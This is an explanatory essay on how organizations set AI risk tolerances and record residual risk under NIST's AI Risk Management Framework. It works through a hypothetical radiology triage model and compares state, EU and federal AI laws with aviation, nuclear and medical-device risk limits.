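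According to the Playbook advice in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, organizations should test systems under stress and in conditions like those of past incidents, and keep comparing test and monitoring results with the tolerance. For the scan model, the most useful stress test would use images from scanners that are new to it, because a change of scanner could cause many errors at once. The comparison also has to continue after release, because a model that was within both limits in January could exceed them in June even if the model hasn't changed.

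Even when a system meets the risk tolerance, the organization separately determines under MANAGE 1.1 whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. If the scan model were expected to cause only 15 harms but did not save radiologists time or get patients treated sooner, the supplier should not release it.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, adapts the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. NIST did not write the profile for products like the scan model, which sorts images rather than generating them, but the supplier could use several of the suggested actions, which are more specific than the Core about what to do when a risk is too high.

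Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST suggests that organizations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them when deciding whether to approve deployment. It also suggests a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Before an organization develops highly capable models, NIST suggests establishing a test plan and a response policy for periodic checks on whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also suggests that organizations reevaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable risks, such as severe harms that are already occurring or large-scale harms that could occur.

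Under the Manage function, NIST suggests that organizations set and regularly review specific criteria for deactivating a system "in accordance with set risk tolerances and appetites". When a system meets the criteria, staff should escalate the incident to whoever has authority over risk. Organizations should also apply their tolerances to models they obtain from others and reassess the risk after adapting such a model.

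The profile's wording is stricter than the Core's for risks above the tolerance. Its suggested action under MANAGE 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring and avoiding these risks, but leaves out accepting them. A company that followed it could not simply accept such a risk. It could still transfer the risk through insurance, which would pay the supplier's legal costs but would not prevent harm to patients.

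The profile suggests no actions for MAP 1.5, on setting a risk tolerance, or MANAGE 1.4, on documenting residual risk. It also has none for GOVERN 2.3 or MAP 3.2. NIST explains that it focused on the main concerns of its public working group, which were governance, the origin of digital content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, and that it may add other subcategories later. It encourages organizations to keep using the general Playbook, so the Playbook's advice on MAP 1.5 still applies to generative AI. But the profile repeatedly refers to an organization's risk tolerance without helping the organization set one for these systems, and it gives no numbers for its approval thresholds.

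Those thresholds may also measure something other than risk. A rule that the scan model must catch 95% of urgent findings would be easy to test, but whether it keeps serious harms below 20 depends on how many scans contain an urgent finding and how often a delay causes injury. If twice as many patients had urgent findings, the model could pass the same test and cause twice as much harm.

### Where the process breaks down

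The comparison in MEASURE 2.6 requires an estimate of risk, and for rare events there may be no good one. The supplier could check its average fairly quickly by following up on missed findings, but the 5% limit on bad years is much harder to verify. If the true chance of a bad year were 10%, twice the limit, the supplier would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. To rule out a chance above 5% with 95% confidence, it would need 59 consecutive years without a bad year, which is much longer than it would keep the model.

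The supplier therefore has to rely on judgment about how mass failures could happen and how often. If its experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 15%, the model would pass on the lowest estimate and fail on the highest. The supplier should decide in advance whether to compare its limit with the middle or the upper end of the range, and record that choice among its assumptions under MAP 1.5.

NIST recognizes the problem but only partly addresses it. Under MEASURE 1.1, organizations document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and the Generative AI Profile suggests explaining why. Under the Playbook's advice on MAP 1.5, an organization may consider not going ahead with a system if mapping its risks is "prohibitively difficult". Not going ahead is a sensible default for a dangerous system, but the wording "may be considered" leaves the choice open. An organization could also list a risk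 as unmeasured, leave it out of the total, and find that the rest is within its tolerance, which in effect treats the unmeasured risk as zero.

If a tolerance is worded vaguely, people can disagree about whether a system has passed. If the supplier's tolerance were "low risk to patients", its sales team could call 40 harms in 100,000 scans low, while its medical director could call 10 high. A numerical tolerance is also unclear unless its terms are defined. If the supplier counted only deaths as serious harms, it could report a much lower total for the same model.

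Some of NIST's wording is confusing. The Playbook's advice on GOVERN 1.3 describes risk tolerances ranging from negligible to critical, with "critical" covering risks that could cause irredeemable losses. Its advice on MANAGE 1.2 calls for more oversight of systems with lower tolerances. Taken literally, this means the systems that could do the most damage would get the least oversight. NIST presumably meant that the *risk* of such a system is critical and that an organization's tolerance for its errors should be low. A company that copied both passages into its policies would have to resolve the conflict.

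An organization can also choose its limit after it sees the test results. NIST does not fix the order of the functions. It says that some steps should logically come before others and that the results of Map are the basis for Measure. This implies that an organization should set its tolerance before testing, but no subcategory requires it to. Suppose the supplier estimated 26 expected harms a year from its tests, and its managers then set the limit at 30. The model would satisfy MEASURE 2.6, but the tolerance would not have affected the decision.

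Changing a limit later can have the same result. In its advice on MANAGE 1.2, NIST suggests that organizations regularly review their tolerances and "re-calibrate, as needed" using information from monitoring. The supplier might tighten its limit after learning that delays are more dangerous than it had thought, or accept a few more errors after finding that the model saves many more lives than expected. However, the advice doesn't distinguish between good reasons like these and a company's wish to raise its limit because its product has exceeded it.

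NIST says that decisions about whether to proceed should be "independent from stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests", but it does not explain how to achieve this when the executives responsible under GOVERN 2.3 also answer for the company's revenue. It would help if the supplier dated and signed its tolerance before testing began, kept every earlier version, and required written reasons for any increase. The supplier could also give someone outside the product team the power to refuse an increase, and keep the old limit in force until that person had decided. Such rules would fit well with NIST's suggestion to document how an organization determines its tolerances, but the supplier would have to write the rules itself.

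## What law and sector rules add

NIST puts law and regulation ahead of an organization's own judgment, so a law that set an acceptable level of risk would bind every organization it covered. Few AI laws set one. Some refer companies back to the AI Risk Management Framework or a similar guide, while others make a company set its own level and let a regulator examine the result. Regulators in aviation and nuclear safety have set numerical levels themselves, but they had better evidence than anyone has for most AI systems.

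### Laws that refer back to the framework

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company that used one had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and run a risk management program.

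The law referred to the AI RMF in two places. First, the program had to be reasonable considering the company's size, the systems it used, the data it processed, and the guidance in the latest AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organization) or in an equivalent framework. Second, a company that found and fixed a violation had a defense against liability if it otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted substitute. The company had to prove that it met these conditions, and it could use the defense only against the state attorney general.

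No company ever used either provision. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST or any level of risk. It drops the requirements for a risk management program and impact assessments. Instead, companies must tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain unfavorable outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

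The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The law will do little for people affected by the bank's fraud system or the hospital scan model, because it excludes fraud prevention and exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from most of its requirements.

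Texas still has a provision of this type in force. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. A company that doesn't fix a violation within 60 days of notice faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the violation is curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it is not.

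Under section 552.105, a court cannot find a company liable for a violation it discovers in one of several ways. Feedback and adversarial testing both qualify, whatever framework the company uses. An internal review qualifies only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Following the profile therefore brings only a narrow benefit, since a company can get the same protection by discovering the violation through testing.

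It is also an odd document to choose, because a court would have to work out what complying with voluntary suggestions means, and because the Texas provision applies even to systems that are not generative. The main Texas bans depend on what a company intended, so the amount of risk barely affects whether it has broken the law, and a system that causes a great deal of unintended harm may violate none of the bans.

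References like these can send a company from the law to the framework and back without giving it a specific limit. Suppose Colorado's 2024 law had taken effect, and an employer wanted to know how often its AI system could wrongly reject qualified applicants with disabilities. The statute would have required the employer to act reasonably, considering the AI RMF. Under the framework, the employer's risk tolerance should follow the law. NIST (2023) also advises using human judgment to choose metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". Neither the legislature nor NIST had named an error rate, so the employer would have had to choose one.

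Colorado's attorney general could have written rules on what a risk management program must contain, and judges could have decided whether particular programs were reasonable. After enough cases, companies might have had a rough idea of how much risk was too much, but Colorado repealed the law before the first case. Laws like these can still do some good by giving companies a reason to test their systems and keep records. But they reward companies for following a process, which a company can do even if its risk tolerance is high.

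### Medical devices

The supplier of the scan model works under stricter rules because its product is a medical device. The main standard is ISO 14971. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2019) publishes the US edition, which is identical to the international text. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but, like the AI RMF, the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels."

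It sets stricter requirements for what the manufacturer does next. The supplier puts its criteria and its method for judging the overall residual risk in a risk management plan. It estimates and reduces each risk, then considers what remains across the whole device, because small risks add up. If the scan model had ten separate causes of error, each expected to produce three serious harms a year, the supplier might accept each one and still reject the total of 30.

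A manufacturer that judges the overall residual risk unacceptable can add safeguards, change the device, or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of this works, it must abandon development, according to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*. If the risk is acceptable, the manufacturer discloses any significant residual risks to users in the device's accompanying documents.

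The order of these steps also closes a gap in the AI RMF. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) stresses that manufacturers need the plan in the initial phases of development, including for the machine learning model itself. A supplier that found 26 expected harms in testing and only then set its limit at 30 would defeat the plan's purpose.

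ISO 14971 is a voluntary standard, but the FDA recognizes it and the EU has adopted a harmonized version, as *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* notes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation legally requires risk management without prescribing specific methods, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*. The regulation also limits the risk a manufacturer can accept. A device's benefits must outweigh its risks, and the manufacturer must reduce those risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

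The scan model shows how the two requirements work together. A version that caused 50 serious harms a year would still be better than the 60 expected without it, so it might pass a simple comparison of benefits and risks. But although the law sets no numerical limit, a supplier that knew how to cut the harms to 20 without losing the benefits could not stop at 50.

The manufacturer keeps a lot of discretion, particularly over how to weigh different harms. Haimerl and Reich calculated the overall risk from classification models that can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. When they changed the ratio between the two risks by a factor of ten, the overall risk rose by as much as 196%. They found that most of the recent papers in their sample used standard performance measures that did not account for these differences.

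The standard acknowledges that people value risks differently. Its introduction calls the manufacturer "one of the stakeholders", along with patients, doctors, governments and the public. The manufacturer still makes the judgment, but for many devices a regulator or other outside reviewer can reject it before a patient is exposed.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies a similar approach to "high-risk" AI in fields such as hiring, credit and education. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to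 be acceptable".

The article does not specify who makes this judgment. Legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the question in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. The European Commission's draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino called unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly. A provider can nearly always make a system a little safer by spending more or making it less useful, so under a strict reading it would never finish reducing risk.

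They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which would have required the provider to make a reasonable judgment, weighing costs and benefits, that the residual risk was acceptable. They also argued that acceptability depends partly on values, which engineers cannot settle by measuring a system more carefully. For such judgments to be legitimate, they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or be involved, and the people affected to have meaningful input.

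The final Act only partly follows this advice. "Technically feasible" is easier to satisfy than "possible", but lawmakers left out "reasonably". In practice the provider makes the first judgment, and for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, it also carries out its own conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. National authorities can investigate and order changes or a withdrawal, but often only after people have started using the system.

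No authority has reviewed a provider's judgment under Article 9, because the duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

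The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, already apply. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They include a safety margin and explain why the criteria are suitable. If a company finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

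The code goes further than MAP 1.5 in the AI RMF because it ties the criteria to an action. Signatories also send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so an outside body can review their reasoning. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. But the companies write their own criteria, so two signatories could set different limits for the same danger.

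### California and the federal agencies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes figures that resemble a limit on risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

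These figures define the size of the harm, but the Act sets no probability above which a risk counts as "material". A one-in-ten chance of such an incident surely would count, while a one-in-a-million chance might be too small. The Act also does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it decides whether to deploy a model. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which can include NIST's. The developer must follow the published framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

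A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while using lenient thresholds, but it can't lawfully publish a strict threshold and ignore it, or raise the threshold without telling anyone. A company that did both would not break any rule under the AI RMF.

Federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment includes a review by someone who did not work directly on the system and a signed acceptance of the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and stop using it if it doesn't meet the required practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

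The memorandum doesn't say how much risk an official may accept. The signature makes one person answerable for the decision, whereas the AI RMF makes executives responsible only in general terms. However, that person may work for the agency that wants the system, and nobody outside the agency has to agree.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set out together to identify the point at which risks from the most capable AI models would be severe without mitigation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of such thresholds. It described government thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks as "vague or high-level".

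### Limits that regulators set in aviation and nuclear power

NIST advises people who manage AI safety risks to "take cues" from fields such as transportation and healthcare. For example, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for large passenger aircraft require system failures with more serious effects to be less likely. The rules use terms such as "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance translates into approximate probabilities.

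| Worst effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators worked out the last figure from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the total among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). They also required that no single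 failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The part of this system most relevant to AI may be its treatment of software errors. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a sensor fails, but a software error is a design mistake that may appear every time a certain situation arises. Aviation regulators require more rigorous development and testing where such an error would do more harm, and do not ask for a failure probability. This difficulty is worse for a trained AI model, because nobody wrote its behavior line by line and an inspector can't check it that way.

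In 1986, after a trial period, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety goals based on the risks people already faced. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. An average American's risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000 a year, so the first goal limited the added risk to five in 10 million a year.

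Nobody could check such a small risk by counting deaths, so the NRC also came to use a target for the reactor itself, that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a country with 100 reactors, this means an average of at most one such accident a century. The NRC used these figures to guide its regulation but did not make the safety goals themselves conditions of a license, so they are less strict than they first appear.

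Both regulators could set these numbers for several reasons. They controlled licenses, so companies had to supply evidence. They had natural units for measuring risk, the flight hour and the reactor-year, and engineers could measure the failure rates of parts. They could also compare the new risk with an existing one, from older aircraft or everyday accidents, which gave them a reason to choose one number over another.

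Regulators set safety goals for nuclear power without the long record of disasters that aviation had. Engineers estimated the risk of a reactor accident by tracing the combinations of failures that could lead to one and multiplying their probabilities. The first major US study of this kind, in 1975, drew heavy criticism for understating its uncertainty, but the NRC used the same general method when it set its goals 11 years later. The lack of past AI catastrophes is therefore not enough to show that nobody can set a limit for AI.

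The method has weaknesses that matter more for AI, though. It depends on a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail, and no one has such a list for a general-purpose model. It also works poorly for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who meets one safeguard looks for a way around it. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, but misuse is one of the main dangers of the most capable AI models.

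Narrower systems are much more like aircraft parts. The scan model has a natural unit, the scan, and it makes enough errors for hospitals to count them. A regulator could set a maximum rate of missed urgent findings today, using the harm patients suffer without the model as the baseline. The regulator would have much more trouble with the supplier's second limit, which covers rare years when the model fails at many hospitals at once.

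### The federal bills before Congress

Congress is considering whether to create such an authority for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the most advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how much they would require before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

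None of the three appears to state an acceptable level of risk, so the regulator would have to decide what counts as dangerous, either in general rules or one model at a time. There is precedent for this in the NRC, which began work in 1975 and licensed reactors for more than a decade before it adopted its safety goals. Even without a stated level, the MONITOR Act would depart most clearly from the AI RMF, because a developer that found its own risks tolerable would still need the government to agree before it could release the model.

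## Working out and recording residual risk

An organization needs to estimate a system's residual risk before it can compare that risk with its risk tolerance. It then documents the residual risk under MANAGE 1.4. NIST does not provide a method for estimating residual risk or a template for recording it, and it defines the term in two ways that can give different totals.

### What each response leaves behind

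In MANAGE 1.3, NIST lists four responses to a serious risk, and they leave different amounts of residual risk. For the supplier of the hospital scan model, the main risk is a missed urgent finding.

To mitigate this risk, the supplier could require hospitals to have a second reader, such as the technician who took the scan, glance at each image the model did not flag and move anything worrying up the queue. The second reader would overlook some findings too, so part of the risk would remain. Guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration on the state's IT systems likewise says that limiting a risk "does not eliminate it".

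If the supplier avoided the risk by withdrawing the model, it would have no residual risk from the model's errors, but hospitals would go back to their old queues, with about 60 serious harms a year. Patients would be worse off than with a model that met the limit of 20 harms.

Accepting a risk leaves it unchanged. This can be reasonable when the risk is small or when the remedies would do more harm than good, for example if another check on every scan delayed treatment for everyone.

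Transferring a risk shifts the cost of the harm to someone else without reducing the harm itself. A cybersecurity course on FedVTE, a federal training site, explains that an insurer has to pay toward recovery if the insured event happens. A contract can have the same effect. If the hospitals agreed to pay all claims over missed findings, the supplier's expected costs would fall to almost nothing, but just as many patients would die or suffer lasting injury.

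A transfer can reduce harm indirectly. An insurer might refuse to cover the supplier unless it tested the model after every scanner update, or a hospital that had to pay claims might watch the model more closely. In both cases the testing or monitoring prevents the harm, so the supplier should record it as mitigation. In the Playbook, NIST counts both transferred and accepted risks as residual, so an insured risk stays in the record. NIST also suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts for legal or oversight requirements that apply to a transfer.

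### The scan model's residual risk

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 scans in a year contain an urgent finding. The model misses 5% of these, and 30% of the misses lead to serious harm. The second reader catches 60% of what the model misses.

The model's performance could also get worse after release, which NIST calls drift. The supplier estimates a 10% chance each year that a scanner update causes undetected drift. In such a year the model would miss 600 urgent findings instead of 100, which would cause 60 further serious harms even with the second reader.

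| Step | Calculation | Result for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent findings | 2% of 100,000 scans | 2,000 |
| Findings the model misses | 5% of 2,000 | 100 |
| Serious harms without a second reader | 30% of 100 | 30 |
| Misses that remain after the second reader | 40% of 100 | 40 |
| Serious harms after the second reader | 30% of 40 | 12 |
| Expected further harms from drift | 10% of 60 | 6 |
| Total expected serious harms | 12 + 6 | 18 |

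The total of 18 is within the supplier's limit of 20 expected harms a year. However, the supplier should expect about 12 harms a year in nine years out of ten and about 72 in the other one, so the chance of more than 50 harms in a year is about 10%, twice the 5% the supplier allows. The model therefore fails the comparison in MEASURE 2.6, even though the second reader has cut the harm from ordinary misses by more than half.

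To pass, the supplier has to reduce the risk from drift. It could test the model on images from each scanner update before hospitals install it. If these tests caught six out of ten harmful updates, the chance of a bad year would fall from 10% to 4%, and the expected total to 12 + (0.04 × 60) = 14.4. The model would then meet both limits.

The supplier could appear to meet the risk tolerance more cheaply by buying insurance. If it insured itself against claims from drift and then left drift out of the calculation, it would report 12 expected harms and almost no chance of a bad year, even though about 72 harms would still occur in one year out of ten.

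The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of missed findings lead to serious harm. In the old queues, 60 of the 2,000 urgent patients, or 3%, suffered serious harm. The supplier is assuming that a missed finding is ten times as likely to seriously harm the patient as an urgent case used to be, perhaps because staff treat unflagged scans as routine and leave them until last. If the true figure were 15%, the original total would be 9 harms instead of 18, and the total for a year with drift would be about 36 instead of 72. The model would then meet both limits without extra testing. A reviewer who saw only the final total could not tell how much it depended on this assumption.

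### Two definitions of residual risk

In Part 1 of the framework, NIST defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", which it takes from ISO Guide 73. In MANAGE 1.4, NIST defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The definitions match for a risk that an organization has done nothing to mitigate, but they can differ for one that it has partly mitigated.

With the second reader, ordinary misses cause 12 expected harms instead of 30. Under the definition in Part 1, those 12 are residual risk, and so are the 6 expected from drift at its original 10% chance, for a total of 18. A literal reading of MANAGE 1.4 counts only the 6 from drift, because the supplier has mitigated the risk of ordinary misses. A more sensible reading is that MANAGE 1.4 covers the unmitigated part of every risk, which brings the total back to 18.

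In the Playbook, NIST describes residual risks as those an organization has chosen to accept or transfer, and suggests marking the ones that are "subject to minimal mitigation", but it doesn't define "minimal". The supplier could therefore argue that a safeguard that prevents 60% of the harm is more than minimal and leave ordinary misses out of the record, even though they would cause twice as much expected harm as drift.

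The wording of MANAGE 1.4 probably came from a public comment. Neither the March nor the August 2022 draft had a subcategory on residual risk. In September, ForHumanity's *NIST AI RMF Draft #2 Feedback* (2022) objected that the framework had no process for handling unmitigated risk. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, defined residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", the phrase NIST later used. A passage in Part 1 about informing users of a system's negative impacts also closely resembles the group's comment.

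ForHumanity compared residual risks to the known side effects of an approved drug. Such side effects remain after the manufacturer has worked to reduce them, so the group probably meant the harm left after mitigation, as ISO does. It wanted NIST to require that users be told about this harm, and called this requirement the most critical change NIST could make. In MANAGE 1.4, NIST called for documentation instead.

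An organization can avoid the confusion by using the ISO definition for each risk and then adding up what remains, but it can add risks only if it measures them in the same unit. The supplier can add 12 and 6 because both are numbers of serious harms, but it can't simply add a false alarm that frightens a patient, or a leak of 50,000 patients' scans, to that total.

In his notes on NIST's August draft, McClean of Avanade warned that organizations would struggle to prioritize risks because they could not measure several of the categories in the same way. He also asked how a company should compare a risk to accurate financial reporting with the risk of unfairly denying someone a loan. The company could convert both into money or points, but it would have to decide how much an unfair refusal matters, and people who disagreed with that judgment could not see it in the total. Separate totals for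 each kind of harm are usually clearer, though they don't produce the single sum that MANAGE 1.4 describes.

Risks can also affect each other, so the supplier can add their expected harms only if each estimate allows for the link. The calculation so far assumes that the second reader catches 60% of misses even in a year with drift. With six times as many misses to find, often of an unfamiliar kind, the second reader might catch only 40%. Of the 600 missed findings, 360 would then remain, and 30% of those, or 108, would cause serious harm. With the original 10% chance of drift, the expected total would be (0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × 108) = 21.6, which exceeds the limit of 20.

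UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) describes such problems using terms from work by Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute. A compounding risk causes harm only when something else also goes wrong, as when drift overwhelms the second reader. In a correlation risk, many copies or users of a system make related errors that tests of a single unit don't reveal, as when one scanner update causes drift at many hospitals. An organization that assesses each risk separately could miss both.

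### A usable record

A good record should let someone who did not make the estimate understand it, question it and find the person who accepted the risk. The table lists what NIST asks for, plus several additions. The example is the supplier's entry for drift after it has started testing scanner updates.

| Item | Does NIST ask for it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Yes (MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 1.4) | A scanner update makes the model miss 600 urgent findings a year instead of 100 |
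| Treatment | Yes, for high-priority risks (MANAGE 1.3) | The supplier tests the model on images from each update before hospitals install it |
| Estimate | Yes, for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (MAP 5.1) | 4% chance a year of 60 further serious harms; 2.4 expected |
| Uncertainty | Partly; the introduction to Measure mentions uncertainty in test results | Experts' estimates of the yearly chance range from 2% to 8% |
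| Main assumptions | Not for each residual risk; added | 30% of misses cause serious harm; the second reader catches 60% of misses even during drift |
| What the supplier accepted or transferred | Yes, in the Playbook (MANAGE 1.4) | It accepts the remaining harm; insurance pays claims above $5 million |
| Who accepted the risk, and when | Not by name; added | The chief medical officer, on January 12 |
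| Next review | Not for each risk; added | July 12, or before any major scanner update |

Some of the additions build on broader requests from NIST, which asks organizations to document roles and responsibilities for managing risk (GOVERN 2.1) and to decide how often to review their risk management process (GOVERN 1.5). In the Playbook, NIST also suggests documenting procedures for accepting risk. A company could do all of this without recording who accepted a particular risk or when that decision would expire. A decision that made sense when five hospitals were trying the model could then still apply after 500 had bought it.

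The range of estimates belongs in the record because the middle one, 4%, meets the supplier's limit on bad years, but the highest, 8%, does not.

Some risks will have no estimate. Under MEASURE 1.1, organizations document the risks they will not or cannot measure, although NIST's August 2022 draft mentioned only those they would not measure. A record should distinguish the two, because a company that chooses not to measure a risk could change its mind, while one that doesn't know how to measure it may have to wait for better methods.

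For example, radiologists who rely on the scan model's flags might become worse at spotting urgent findings themselves. The supplier may have no good way to predict how many patients this would harm. Its record should describe the risk, explain why there is no estimate, and name the person who decided to go ahead anyway. In MEASURE 3.2, NIST also calls for organizations to consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess. Hospitals could occasionally ask radiologists to read old scans without the flags, to check whether their accuracy has fallen. Until the supplier has such results, it should report its total as 14.4 expected harms plus an unknown number from lost skill.

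NIST suggests recording residual risks in the organization's risk response plans and storing the documents securely where the relevant staff can find them. A company with a risk register could use it instead of creating new files. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) covers the equivalent work for cybersecurity, including how to add priorities and responses to a register.

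### Which risks need a response

NIST narrowed MANAGE 1.3 as it revised the framework. It similarly narrowed MEASURE 1.1, which covers choosing how to measure risks, but then partly reversed that change.

| Version | Risks that need a planned response (MANAGE 1.3) | Risks to measure (MEASURE 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, March 2022 | Enumerated risks | Enumerated risks |
| NIST, August 2022 | The most significant risks | The most significant risks |
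| NIST, January 2023 | Risks deemed high priority | Enumerated risks, starting with the most significant |

"Enumerated" risks are those the organization has identified and listed. In August, NIST also added that organizations should document their responses. This made MANAGE 1.3 more demanding for the largest risks, though it no longer covered the rest.

The UC Berkeley researchers objected to both of the August changes and asked NIST to refer to "identified risks" instead. They acknowledged that an organization might only monitor or accept many of its lesser risks. But some would be cheap enough to be worth reducing, and the researchers thought an organization should choose what to do about every risk it had identified rather than ignore all but the most significant. The final text of MEASURE 1.1 is close to what they wanted, but that of MANAGE 1.3 is not.

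In *Framing Risk*, NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive and waste scarce resources, which is a reason to set priorities. A company that wrote a detailed plan for every conceivable fault might have less time for the dangerous ones. The researchers did not ask companies to eliminate every risk or treat all risks equally. Accepting a risk counts as a response, so a minor risk might need only a line in the record with a name beside it.

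Their objection is stronger because small risks can add up to an unacceptable total, as ISO 14971 recognizes. Suppose the scan model also had six minor faults, each expected to cause one serious harm a year. Together they would raise the total from 14.4 to 20.4, just above the limit. If the supplier didn't consider any of them a high priority, it could follow MANAGE 1.3 without planning a response. The faults would still belong in the record under MANAGE 1.4, which covers all unmitigated risks, but the record might not contain a decision about them.

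### How federal agencies accept cybersecurity risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), the older framework that federal agencies use for their information systems, has a stricter procedure for accepting security and privacy risks. Only the authorizing official, the senior manager who approves a system, can accept the remaining risk, and the official cannot delegate the decision.

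Before the authorizing official decides whether to approve a system, assessors check whether its safeguards work and report any deficiencies. The team that owns the system can fix a deficiency and have the assessors check again, or write a rebuttal, but the original finding stays in the report. The authorizing official then receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, a schedule for fixing known problems, and a summary. After consulting the organization's senior official for risk management, the authorizing official approves or refuses the system.

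An approval comes with terms and conditions and normally an expiry date. An agency with strong continuous monitoring can replace the expiry date with regular reviews, where the approving official must decide again whether the risk is acceptable. If the official accepts a deficiency, it does not have to be listed in the schedule of fixes, but it stays in the assessment reports, and staff monitor it for changes in the risk.

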